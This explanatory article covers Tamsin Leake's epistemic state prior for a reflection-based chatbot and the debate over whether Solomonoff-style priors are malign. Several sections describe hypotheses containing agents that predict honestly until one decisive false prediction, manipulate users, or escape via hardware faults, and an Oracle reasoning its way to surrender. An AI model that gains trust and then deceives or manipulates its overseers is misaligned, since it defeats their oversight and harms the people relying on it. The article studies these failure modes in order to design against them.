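# The epistemic state prior: Tamsin Leake's proposal for a prior without malign hypotheses

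## Why a prior over programs might favour manipulative hypotheses

The epistemic state prior (ESP) is a proposed way for an AI system to form its first guesses about the person it is talking to. AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake described it in August 2024 in *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Leake's AI would form hypotheses about what the user believes, and how firmly, rather than about which computer programs could have produced the user's words. The post is a short sketch, and Leake calls its mathematics "mostly pseudomath". It aims to avoid a sort of failure that fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised as a concern in 2016, in which a predictor that considers all possible programs may come to rely on programs that contain scheming agents.

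The worry is a strange one, and it makes little sense without some idea of what a prior over programs is.

### Priors and programs

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence. If two people watch a coin land heads five times in a row, the one who began by thinking trick coins are common will be more suspicious of the coin than the one who began by thinking they are very rare. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual Bayesian view, which is that rationality requires beliefs to be consistent with one another and to change properly with evidence, but does not specify which prior to start with.

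In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single starting point for every prediction problem. The hypotheses are all computer programs. Write the data as a string *z* of zeros and ones. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, then gives *z* the probability

$$M(z) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *z*, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The halving is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The chance of hitting one particular 1,000-bit program is $2^{-1000}$, and $M(z)$ is the chance that whatever program comes out will start by printing *z*. In the words of Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, "the likely strings are those with many short explanations". To predict what follows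 0101, compare $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$ and scale the two numbers so that they add up to one.

Under this prior, if one predictor in the mixture has weight *w*, the mixture must give any data at least *w* times the probability that predictor gives it, because the predictor's share is one term in a sum with no negative terms. Sterkenburg takes logarithms to show that the mixture's total error exceeds the predictor's by at most $-\log w$, where the error on each observation is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to it. For a predictor with weight $2^{-1000}$, the bound is 1,000 bits, however long the data go on. So if some short program predicts the world well, the mixture will soon predict it well too. But the bound limits only the total error, not *which* predictions go wrong, and Christiano's argument depends on this limitation.

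No computer can calculate $M$. $M$ also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "universal machine" that runs the programs, because program length varies with the machine. Switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg points out that for any given piece of data, this constant can be arbitrarily large.

So nobody will build an AI on the exact Solomonoff prior. Leake expects designers to use something similar, either a version that also penalises running time or the implicit prior of a neural network.

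### Christiano's argument

The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to shorter programs, however long they take to run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four ways to predict what a person will type next: simulate the person and their surroundings, simulate the whole Earth, simulate the universe from its beginning, or simulate some other universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The third program may well be shorter than the second, since the start of a universe can be easier to describe than a planet in mid-history. But it takes many bits to specify the one person (in Christiano's example, the one camera) whose data the program should report. Christiano claims that the fourth program, though it looks absurd, may be the shortest of the four.

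Roughly, the argument is that some very simple rules produce rich worlds. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. If such a world runs for long enough, agents with preferences will probably evolve somewhere in it and spread. They study their physics and find it simple enough that a short program generates their world. They then realise that anyone who uses the universal prior gives that program a lot of weight.

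That program also needs a rule for reading an output from the world, such as "report this cell every thousand ticks". The agents can't see the rule, but they can work out which reading rules are shortest and write a forecast to all the places those rules read from. To make the forecast, they look for worlds where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and they reproduce the data that person is observing. Their forecasts come true, so their program keeps its weight while less accurate programs lose theirs. Later, when something they want depends on a prediction, they falsify it. In Xu's example, which he admits is contrived, the question is what program to write and run next, and the agents could answer with one that brings them into the predictor's world.

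A malign hypothesis predicts well until a false prediction would serve the goals of agents inside it. Leake calls these hypotheses "demons". A prior is malign if it gives them enough weight to steer important predictions. Xu argues that the program behind a malign hypothesis needs no explicit instruction to lie, because the agents arrive at that plan by themselves.

The agents also have to find the right camera, so their advantage still needs explaining. Christiano explains it with what people in this debate call the anthropic update; anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is in a position to reason at all. The agents know that they have influence only where someone uses a version of the prior that favours their world, and they care only about decisions with large consequences. They can therefore ignore everywhere else and concentrate their predictions on the places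 that remain. An honest program that simulates our universe can't narrow down the places in this way, so it has to specify the planet and the sensor bit by bit.

Xu guesses that perhaps one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a suitable version of the prior, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. In program length, the first guess is worth 20 to 30 bits and the second about 10. A combined advantage of 30 to 40 bits multiplies a program's weight by between about a billion and a trillion. Xu says he is unsure of the inputs, and small changes in the number of bits change the result enormously, so the estimate is better read as a reason to take the effect seriously than as a measurement of it.

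Xu also estimates how long a description of the agents' world would have to be. Programmers competing to write the shortest possible code have written the Game of Life in 6 bytes in one language, and in 32, 39 or 96 bytes in others. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the reading rule, for a total of about 16, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he estimates that a predictor would have taken in a million bytes or more of observations before it faced an important decision. The 8 bytes are the least certain part of the estimate, since nobody has exhibited an 8-by-8 pattern that grows into anything like a mind. But even a pattern a hundred times larger would keep the total under 1,000 bytes.

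Only the difference in total length between the two programs affects their relative weight. The million bytes don't favour the agents by themselves, because the honest program has to account for the same observations. Suppose, for example, that just two programs fit all the data so far: a direct one of 1,000 bits, and one of 990 bits that simulates a world of agents who are forecasting the data. Their weights are $2^{-1000}$ and $2^{-990}$, a ratio of 1 to 1,024, so the predictor gives the simulator program about 99.9% of its confidence. If the agents now announce a 1 where the direct program predicts 0, the predictor expects a 1. When the 0 arrives, it rules out the simulator program for good. The agents can mislead the predictor only once, but that false prediction may already have led to an irreversible decision.

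The earlier guarantee does not prevent this either, because it allows the predictor 1,000 bits of error relative to the direct program, and that single false prediction adds only about 10. If the direct program were instead the shorter one by 10 bits, the agents' program would get only 0.1% of the predictor's confidence. The outcome depends on which program is shorter, and nobody knows how to write out either of them.

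### Whether the argument holds

The discussion site LessWrong has an index page called *Malign Prior Arguments*, which lists ten posts on the question, dated from 2018 to 2025. No computer can run the Solomonoff prior, so people can't test the argument by experiment and instead dispute whether each of its steps is possible.

*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 27 August 2024) argues that because the universal prior is uncomputable, agents living inside a computer program can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who does. The people they study must be using a computable substitute, and any substitute that works well in practice will favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that has to run an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the substitute gives the agents hardly any weight. They can reason about the substitute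 but have little influence over it, and they can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to use that influence.

Timing is a further problem. If the substitute runs the agents' world as one of its hypotheses, a simulation of its users contains a copy of the agents, and that copy runs slower than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, the agents may already have passed that moment.

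A commenter compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a replica of the government. The commenter also defends idealised models in general, noting that computer scientists learn a lot from worst-case running times even though real programs rarely hit the worst case. nostalgebraist replies that some idealisations leave out what decides the outcome, as a model of airflow does if it ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing. The commenter grants that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would not be open to such manipulation, because no agent inside it could forecast better than the honest alternatives. The two still disagree about predictors that fall short of this, which probably means all the ones anybody will build.

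David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (November 2024), he imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that always tries to predict honestly. Humanity asks it whether, ten years on, the President will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation, or of having given in to its territorial demands. Ordinary calculations favour war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating a lone Oracle at a turning point in history takes little compute, so there may be millions of these simulations for every real case, and it is probably in one. They would be run by someone who wants to influence the decisions of real Oracles. The Oracle concludes that the likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they would show it an approving President only if it recommended surrender.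 It therefore recommends surrender, without lying at any point.

This version of the argument depends on there being many simulations, whereas in Christiano's a single simulation is enough if it sits in a world with a short description. Matolcsi traces the failure to two sources. The Oracle and the humans disagree about how likely they are to be in a simulation, and the humans asked for bare probabilities when they should have asked for probabilities weighted by how much each case matters (a decision in the real universe affects far more than one in a brief simulation). If he is right, counting the bits in programs is not the only source of the problem. He also concedes that the question is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

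Cole Wyeth used to doubt the argument, thinking that if the universal prior gives the simulation hypothesis serious weight, then perhaps we should too, and there is no attack to worry about. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025) explains what was wrong with this reasoning. A human forecaster knows from the outset that the data come to a thinking being, but the universal prior doesn't assume this. Under that prior, the data might come from the inside of a star, and a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a decision maker. If a civilisation simulates only decision makers, a program that describes the civilisation can leave out most of those bits. The program must still describe the civilisation's physics, and Wyeth can't tell whether that takes more bits than specifying "attached to a decision maker" directly.

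Wyeth therefore says that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but it requires a lot of the simulating world. That world must be simple, and intelligence must evolve there without being written in. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They also need vast computing power, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't easily predict. Every important moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody will interfere, although Wyeth expects this evidence to build up slowly, perhaps over many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

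A reader replied that a version of the prior limited to programs of a certain length and running time keeps the guarantee on total error and seems to behave sensibly. Another answered that a hypothesis with goals can wait indefinitely before making the one false prediction that serves its goals. The made-up example above supports the second reader, because a bound of 1,000 bits on total error easily allows a false prediction that adds 10 bits.

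Abram Demski noticed one of the obstacles: the agents must evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment in their world's history may take too many bits. His essay *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025) comes close to the theme of Leake's post on the epistemic state prior. In it, he asks what would justify people in trusting an AI's reasoning, and offers a long list of marks of credible reasoning. One is that the prior "is close to human priors, or priors humans justifiably endorse". He also remarks that Solomonoff's theory leaves the choice of universal machine open, and that malign prior arguments show such choices can be important. Leake had gone further fifteen months earlier by proposing a prior about one particular human's beliefs.

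## The chatbot that needs a prior over its user

Leake wrote the ESP for a particular chatbot, whose code is in *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. Every second, the chatbot tries to work out what its user would write after a very long period of reflection, and prints the result. To do this, it needs hypotheses about who the user is, and therefore a prior over users.

### What the program does each second

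The program relies on an oracle that nobody knows how to build. The oracle takes a time limit and a scoring function, which gives a number to every possible answer, and returns an answer with a pretty good score. Leake stipulates that the oracle optimises the answer only for its score. An ordinary powerful optimiser might return an answer that also manipulates whoever reads it or exploits a fault in the computer's memory chips. Leake calls the oracle "magical", and the assumption is a large one, because it removes the whole problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its designers gave it. The problem of choosing the goal remains, and Leake thinks the prior matters there.

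The scoring function can be a formula that no computer could evaluate in practice. The oracle only has to make a good guess about it, much as a mathematician can bet on an unproved conjecture.

The program keeps a history of the conversation, which starts empty. Each second it writes a scoring function based on the history so far, gives it to the oracle with a one-second limit, and prints the message the oracle returns. It then reads whatever the user has typed (often nothing, since it doesn't wait for a reply) and adds both texts to the history.

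The difficult part is the scoring function, which covers every possible user model. A user model is a pair. *user0* is the user's state at the start of the chat, before the program has printed anything. *step* is a rule that takes the user's current state and the chatbot's latest message, and gives the user's next state and whatever they type. Leake leaves the format open and mentions neural networks as one option. There is a prior over each half of the pair, and a model's weight is the product of the two:

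$$\text{weight} = \Delta_{user0}(user0) \times \Delta_{step}(step)$$

A model's weight counts only if the model reproduces the history. The program starts the model at `user0`, feeds it the chatbot's real first message, and compares what it types with what the user really typed, then does the same for every later second. Leake asks only for a model "accurate enough to match observations", but `step` contains no randomness, so the code rules out any model that doesn't reproduce every character, including typos, in the right second.

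Next comes the counterfactual loop, a process of reflection that never actually takes place. In it, user0 receives the transcript and adds to it for as long as they like, until they type an agreed phrase. The text then passes to a fresh copy of user0, who remembers nothing of the previous round. This continues until some copy types another phrase that ends the loop. If the result equals the message being scored and is no longer than 1,000 bytes, the model adds its weight to the message's score. Otherwise it adds zero, so a model of a user who would reflect forever contributes nothing.

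As written, the code doesn't quite do this. It passes the imagined user an empty message every second and never shows them the transcript, so they would have to reply to a conversation they hadn't read. The result also contains the entire transcript, not just the new text, so no answer could fit into 1,000 bytes once the conversation was longer than that. Both look like slips that would be easy to fix. Leake's description makes clear that the chatbot is meant to print what the reflection "would append to the conversation".

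The loop resembles Leake's earlier proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* describes QACI as a way to implement a long reflection, and *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, expresses it mathematically. In QACI, an AI sends its user a large random file, and the user thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question. Each imagined day can pass notes to the next. QACI requires the AI to find the user inside a model of the whole world, while the chatbot only has to model someone typing.

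### Why the user at the start does the steering

The program consults user0, the user as they were before the chatbot printed its first message, so nothing the chatbot prints can change who that person was. If the program instead consulted the user as they are an hour into the conversation, a chatbot that changed the user's mind would also change its own target, and manipulating the user could become an easy way to score well. Leake says that using user0 "helps prevent hijacking scenarios", which seems about right. It doesn't rule them out, because once someone repairs the code so that user0 reads the transcript, the transcript will include whatever a manipulated user typed later, and user0 might find it persuasive.

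Leake also says that the design avoids the "5-and-10 problem", a puzzle about agents that reason about their own code. Such an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is vacuously true, because it never takes the $10. An agent that acts on such statements can end up taking the $5. Leake doesn't explain how the chatbot avoids this, but the scoring function contains no statement about what would follow if the program printed a given message. It compares each message with the result of the loop, and for a given history that result is the same whatever the program prints next. Leake made a similar point in *one shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory* about an earlier design, in which the AI also had to work out the answer to a fixed question.

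### What the prior must contain

Leake thinks the prior doesn't need to include the true hypothesis, an exact model of the user. A model that gets the user's childhood wrong can still be good enough if it fits the observations and would, if given power, hand that power back to the real user. Leake calls handing back power "cooperating back to the real user", and a model with both properties is an aligned hypothesis.

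Leake states the condition in terms of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The condition is that if an AI carried out the model's CEV, the model would use the opportunity to build and run the physical user's CEV.

This assumes a lot about the user. If they discovered that they might be an imperfect copy inside an AI's calculation, they would have to defer to the original rather than act on their own slightly different wishes. They would also have to be able to tell the AI who the original is. And the copy must keep this disposition despite the model's errors. Leake does say that the approach depends on picking "a good user". But an ordinary chat gives a person few chances to show what they would do with great power, so a model could match every word of the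 conversation and still be wrong about the trait that matters most.

The prior therefore has to give aligned hypotheses some weight, and the AI must be able to find them after enough chatting. Until then, the prior must not give malign hypotheses enough weight to make the AI manipulate its user or escape through a hardware fault. This limit applies from the first second, when the history is empty, so every user model passes the history check and the prior alone determines what the chatbot prints.

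### Adding and multiplying the weights

Suppose there are only three user models. The first has weight 0.5, and its counterfactual loop ends in "yes". The second has weight 0.3, and its loop ends in "no". The third has weight 0.2 and contradicts the history.

| Message | Model with weight 0.5 | Model with weight 0.3 | Model with weight 0.2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
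| "no" | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Yes" wins if the program adds the contributions, but the code in the post multiplies them. Leake explains that this is "because we're doing geometric expectation" and that a sum would give the usual arithmetic kind. On a literal reading, multiplication gives every message a score of zero, because a single model that fails a test makes the whole product zero. The scores then give the oracle no basis for choosing a message. Removing the model that contradicts the history doesn't help, since the "yes" and "no" models still reduce each other's answers to zero.

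A real geometric expectation works differently. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, defines it as a product in which each value is raised to the power of its probability:

$$G[f] = \prod_x f(x)^{P(x)}$$

The probabilities are exponents here, but factors in Leake's code. *unpacking geometric rationality* (December 2025) explains the exponents through shareholder votes, where an owner with three votes gets their factor multiplied in three times.

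To use this formula, the program would first have to drop the models that contradict the history and rescale the rest, to 0.625 for "yes" and 0.375 for "no". It would also need a score above zero for a mismatch, because zero to any positive power is zero. With 1 for a match and, for example, 0.01 for a mismatch, "yes" gets $0.01^{0.375}$, or about 0.18, and "no" gets $0.01^{0.625}$, or about 0.06, so "yes" wins again. As long as every model scores a message as simply right or wrong, the geometric expectation puts the messages in the same order as the sum does, since both go up with the share of weight that agrees.

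### How malign hypotheses could survive the evidence

Leake thinks the design would fail mainly if malign hypotheses dominate the distributions over user0 and step. The user model may then still behave malignly, even with many constraints from the conversation.

The code shows why more conversation may not help. Evidence can only remove a model or leave it alone, so it never changes the ratio between two models that both fit. Suppose that 99% of the starting weight belongs to models that will get the user's typing wrong, 0.9% to malign models that imitate the user perfectly, and 0.1% to aligned ones. A long chat removes the 99%. The malign models then hold 90% of the remaining weight, and they keep that share as long as they continue to imitate the user. Christiano's argument is a reason to fear proportions like these when the prior favours short programs.

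The counterfactual loop makes this worse. A malign hypothesis loses weight when it predicts the next observation wrongly, but the long reflection never happens, so no observation can contradict a false prediction of its result. A malign model could predict exactly what the user types in the real chat and still produce a manipulative message every time the program runs it through the loop. The user might object to the message, but the objection is just more text for the model to predict. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made the same point about AI systems that choose actions: "counterfactual predictions can never be falsified". If that is right, the prior has to keep malign models rare from the beginning, because we can't rely on the chat to remove them later.

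### Two ways of living with a bad prior

Leake briefly considers whether a different decision rule, such as geometric expectation, could make up for a bad prior. Leake doubts that geometric expectation removes any weight from malign hypotheses, and expects it only to change how they exert influence. That could help, but it would be hard to work out how much. The example above supports Leake's doubt. With malign models at 90% and aligned ones at 10%, and the same scores of 1 and 0.01, the malign message has a geometric expectation of about 0.63 and the aligned one about 0.016.

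The geometric rule would matter more if models could rate messages by degrees, because it favours messages that no model rates very badly. If the "yes" and "no" models both gave "probably" a 0.6, "probably" would beat "yes" by 0.6 to 0.18 under the geometric rule and narrowly lose under the arithmetic one. But a compromise between an honest answer and a manipulative one isn't obviously safe.

The other candidate doesn't use probabilities for the parts of the prior that nobody can specify. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Knightian uncertainty as uncertainty with no grounds for constructing a prior. An agent can respond with the maximin rule, which compares actions by their worst expected result under any hypothesis the agent admits and chooses the action whose worst result is best.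 Kosoy and collaborators built infra-Bayesianism around this rule, for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment.

Leake worries that such an AI might never do anything, because there will always be some hypothesis under which any action other than doing nothing is a bad idea, but adds that this may be a misunderstanding of Knightian uncertainty. A commenter on the post thought it was, because the uncertainty in infra-Bayesianism is about the limits on which hypotheses one can find or write down, and the adversary is there mostly to make the proofs work. This fits what Kosoy tells Filan, that the agent chooses "as if" an adversary were picking the worst distribution from a set. Leake replied that whether one imagines an adversary or is merely cautious, there is probably a hypothesis that rules out any given reasonable action.

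Leake is right about the rule, but how much reward an agent loses by following it depends on which hypotheses the designers admit. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two slot-machine arms, one paying out 30% of the time and the other 70%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret (the expected reward it gave up compared with the best policy) was 9.6, against 609.6 for a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1%. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so in a safe world these regrets are equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times and once, respectively.

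That agent was overcautious, but it did act, because one arm had a better worst case than the other. For Leake's chatbot, the worst cases might be equal. If both the "yes" and the "no" model are admissible, each answer scores zero under one of them, so the maximin rule can't choose between the answers.

Kosoy hopes to deal with malign priors through a different part of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. There, a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, and the agent looks for where its own code is running in it. Kosoy conjectures that such an agent would not conclude that it lives in a simulation when others in the same universe have no reason to think so. Leake keeps the ordinary expected value calculation and tries to improve its prior by replacing the distributions over user0 and step with the ESP.

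## How the epistemic state prior assigns beliefs to the user

Leake writes $P_u(h, \varphi)$ for the probability the user gives to the statement φ after the conversation history *h*. If the history is empty, this is the probability the user gave to φ before the chatbot printed anything. The user's epistemic state at a given moment is the list of these probabilities, one for every statement the formal language can express. The ESP is a set of rules about which lists are likely.

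In these formulas φ is a written expression. In standard probability theory, all mathematical truths count as the same proposition because they hold in the same circumstances, so they all get the same probability. Leake's example is whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Under this theory, whichever answer is right is the same proposition as 2 + 2 = 4, yet plenty of people are sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and unsure whether P equals NP.

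*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since anything implies a mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. Leake avoids this by assigning probabilities to pieces of text. Two statements can then have different probabilities even if they are mathematically equivalent, unless one of the rules relates their probabilities.

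Leake imagines a user who states a few beliefs formally. They assign probability 0.99 to "if a < b and b < c, then a < c", 0.95 to "the Moon is smaller than the Earth", and 0.95 to "the Earth is smaller than the Sun". The AI should infer that they assign much more than 0.5 to "the Moon is smaller than the Sun", which they never mentioned. A fully coherent user would assign it at least 0.89, because the probability that at least one of the three stated beliefs is false is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.11.

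Leake wants the user's beliefs to be "fairly coherent", but not fully. A fully coherent user would be certain of every theorem, and no such person exists. If the user's beliefs were completely incoherent, the AI couldn't infer the fourth claim from the other three.

Others have looked for this middle ground. Christiano himself wrote a report on it. The abstract, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), describes the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), the philosophers Elga and Rayo represent one mind by a family of probability functions, with batches of "obvious" logical information becoming available as the thinker's attention shifts.

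### The exact rules

Leake starts with a few rules that hold without exception. The user is certain of "true" (⊤) and rejects "false" (⊥):

$$P_u(h, \top) = 1, \qquad P_u(h, \bot) = 0$$

The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one:

$$P_u(h, \varphi) = 1 - P_u(h, \neg\varphi)$$

And the order of the two halves of an "and" or an "or" makes no difference:

$$P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \psi) = P_u(h, \psi \wedge \varphi), \qquad P_u(h, \varphi \vee \psi) = P_u(h, \psi \vee \varphi)$$

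Leake might add other rules, such as treating "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The rules are meant to keep anyone's confidence from depending on trivial rewording. Leake leaves out distributivity, which turns "φ and (ψ or χ)" into "(φ and ψ) or (φ and χ)", because using it is closer to real inference and Leake doesn't want to assume that the user infers perfectly.

The first rule covers only the symbols ⊤ and ⊥, so the user can still doubt that "it is raining or it isn't". The rule about order, as written, applies only to a whole statement. It equates "(A and B) and C" with "C and (A and B)", but not with "(B and A) and C". Applying the rewritings to parts of statements too would fix this, and is probably what Leake intends.

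### Default uncertainty and stability

The remaining rules are softer. Each one says that some quantity probably lies near a certain value, and Leake expresses this with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The first is a default for statements about which the AI knows nothing:

$$P_u(h, \varphi) \sim \Delta_0$$

The sign ∼ means "follows the distribution", and Δ₀ is a bell curve centred on 1/2. That centre is clearly sensible for some statements, such as "the googolth digit of π is odd", which LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives an intuitive probability of 0.5. It is a poor start for statements like "the digit is a 7", which should get about 0.1. The default pulls all ten statements of this kind towards 0.5, for a total of 5, so other rules have to lower them. A bell curve also extends below 0 and above 1, so someone would have to cut off the ends.

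The next rule says that beliefs are stable over time. The history grows by one exchange per second, so if $h'$ is the history one second after $h$, the rule is

$$P_u(h, \varphi) - P_u(h', \varphi) \sim \Delta_h$$

with a bell curve centred on zero. Slow drift is still possible. If each second's change were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the standard deviation after an hour would be 60 times larger, or 0.06.

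Leake then offers an optional rule about the rate of change. With $h''$ for the history after another second, it is

$$\left[P_u(h, \varphi) - P_u(h', \varphi)\right] - \left[P_u(h', \varphi) - P_u(h'', \varphi)\right] \sim \Delta_{h'}$$

The curve is again centred on zero, so a belief should move by about the same amount each second as it did in the second before. Leake expects this to produce S-shaped curves, in which a belief starts to move, speeds up and levels off.

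Some of a person's beliefs do change gradually, but others change suddenly when the person reads a headline or notices a mistake in a proof. Bell curves assign almost no probability to large jumps. Suppose the stability rule has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a belief goes from 0.2 to 0.8 within ten seconds. Under that rule alone, ten equal steps are about $10^{28}$ times as likely as one sudden jump. The AI would have to conclude that the user had been changing their mind before they saw the headline, or that they hadn't really changed it. A distribution with thicker tails would probably model people's beliefs better.

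### The pull towards coherence

The most important of the soft rules connects different statements:

$$P_u(h, \varphi) - \left[P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \psi) + P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \neg\psi)\right] \sim \Delta_\wedge$$

If φ is true, ψ is either true or false, so the two cases in the brackets cover every way φ could be true. Their probabilities should add up to that of φ, and a bell curve centred on zero represents the assumption that they roughly do.

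Leake says the rule is inspired by page 3 of "MIRI truthiness", which is almost certainly *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's 2013 announcement of the draft, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, lists its authors as Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They mainly address a different problem, showing that a sufficiently expressive language can contain its own probability function, though not its own definition of truth, if one tolerates an arbitrarily small error in what the language can express about that function.

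*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* gives P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) as the first of three axioms, which its notes place on page 3. The other two give probability 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction. Together the axioms are supposed to guarantee full coherence, which means that the probabilities behave as if each possible world had a weight and P(φ) were the total weight of the worlds where φ is true.

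Readers of the walkthrough doubted that three axioms were enough, because they couldn't use them to prove that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p". They proposed adding a version of the first axiom with the order swapped. Leake's exact rule about order serves the same purpose.

To see the soft rule at work, suppose the user claims 0.5 for "φ and ψ" and 0.2 for "φ and not ψ", but makes no claim about φ alone. Full coherence would require 0.7, while the default would suggest 0.5. Leake doesn't say how to combine the two. One possible reading treats them as independent bell curves and multiplies them, which gives an average weighted by one over the square of each standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for the default and 0.05 for the coherence rule, the weights are 16 and 400:

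$$P_u(h, \varphi) \approx \frac{16 \times 0.5 + 400 \times 0.7}{16 + 400} \approx 0.69$$

The same rule applies to ψ and to the negations of both statements. Solving for all of them at once, with the same standard deviations, changes the answer only from 0.692 to 0.688.

So the rule can work, at least in a small case. But multiplying the curves is a guess. Leake asks how to make several priors "tug against each other" and doesn't know. Multiplying also causes a problem in larger cases, because there are infinitely many statements ψ to split φ by, and many of them are equivalent, such as "ψ", "not not ψ" and "not not not not ψ". If the designers let the exact rules rewrite parts of statements, these all express the same constraint, and multiplying their curves counts it repeatedly until the soft rule becomes an exact one. Leake wonders whether to weight the rule by how simple ψ is or how closely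 it is related to φ. Weights that fall quickly as ψ gets longer would prevent the problem.

There is a worse gap. Imagine a user who works out the probability of every "and" by multiplying, as if all statements were unrelated. For this user,

$$P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \psi) + P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \neg\psi) = P_u(h, \varphi)\left[P_u(h, \psi) + 1 - P_u(h, \psi)\right] = P_u(h, \varphi)$$

and the soft rule holds perfectly for every pair of statements. So do all the exact rules, if the user treats "or" in the matching way. But someone like this who gives "it is raining" a probability of 0.5 also gives 0.25 to "it is raining and it is not raining". The pull towards coherence does nothing to correct them, because Leake kept the first of the 2013 axioms and dropped most of the other two.

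Leake suggests that the axioms of logic, together with this rule, might be enough for consistency. That may be right, but much of the consistency would have to come from the axioms. They would also have to be soft, or the user would again be certain of every tautology. Leake's example about the Moon also needs a rule connecting "or" with "and", because its first claim is an "if … then", which becomes an "or". None of the listed rules makes that connection, but De Morgan's laws do and would be a natural addition.

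Another way to make beliefs roughly consistent is to measure how far apart statements are. Leake imagines a set of inference rules, or a distribution over such sets that the AI can update, where each inference adds some distance. If A is 10 away from the user's beliefs, and B is 24 away from those beliefs plus A, then B is at most 34 away from the user's beliefs, since there may be a shorter route. This would explain why people are sure of 2 + 2 = 4 but not of a theorem with a long proof. Leake gives no formula for turning a distance into a probability, though, and worries that the inference rules would bring back the kind of prior that the ESP is supposed to replace.

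### The size of a mind in bits

The last two rules concern how much the user believes in total. Leake defines Full-Knowledge(*h*) as the event of learning every one of the user's actual probabilities after history *h*. The information content of an event *e*, in bits, is $I(e) = -\log_2 P(e)$, so an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. The first rule is

$$I(\text{Full-Knowledge}(h) \mid \text{axioms above}) \sim \Delta_I$$

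where Δ_I is a bell curve centred on the designers' estimate of how many bits a person's epistemic state contains. A belief that follows from the user's other beliefs adds little to the total, and an unexpected one adds a lot. Designers who wanted a pure simplicity prior could instead put the peak of the curve at zero, so that smaller states were always likelier.

The second rule does the same for change:

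$$I(\text{Full-Knowledge}(h') \mid \text{Full-Knowledge}(h) \wedge \text{axioms above}) \sim \Delta_{h+}$$

This is the number of bits needed to learn what the user believes now, given everything they believed a second ago. The curve is centred on an estimate of how much a person's beliefs change per second.

These rules matter a great deal to Leake because they limit the size of a hypothesis without reference to programs. Size here means how surprising the hypothesis is, given the other rules.

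Taken literally, however, both quantities are infinite. A probability can be any real number between 0 and 1, and under a smooth curve each exact value has probability zero, which makes its information content infinite. Rounding solves this for a single statement. There are 101 possible values to the nearest hundredth, and if all are equally likely, learning the right one takes about 6.7 bits. In the example above, where the two claims already put the probability of φ near 0.69, it takes about 4.3 bits on average. But the language contains infinitely many statements, and if each leaves even a little uncertainty, the total may still be infinite. The designers would probably have to limit the length of the statements as well.

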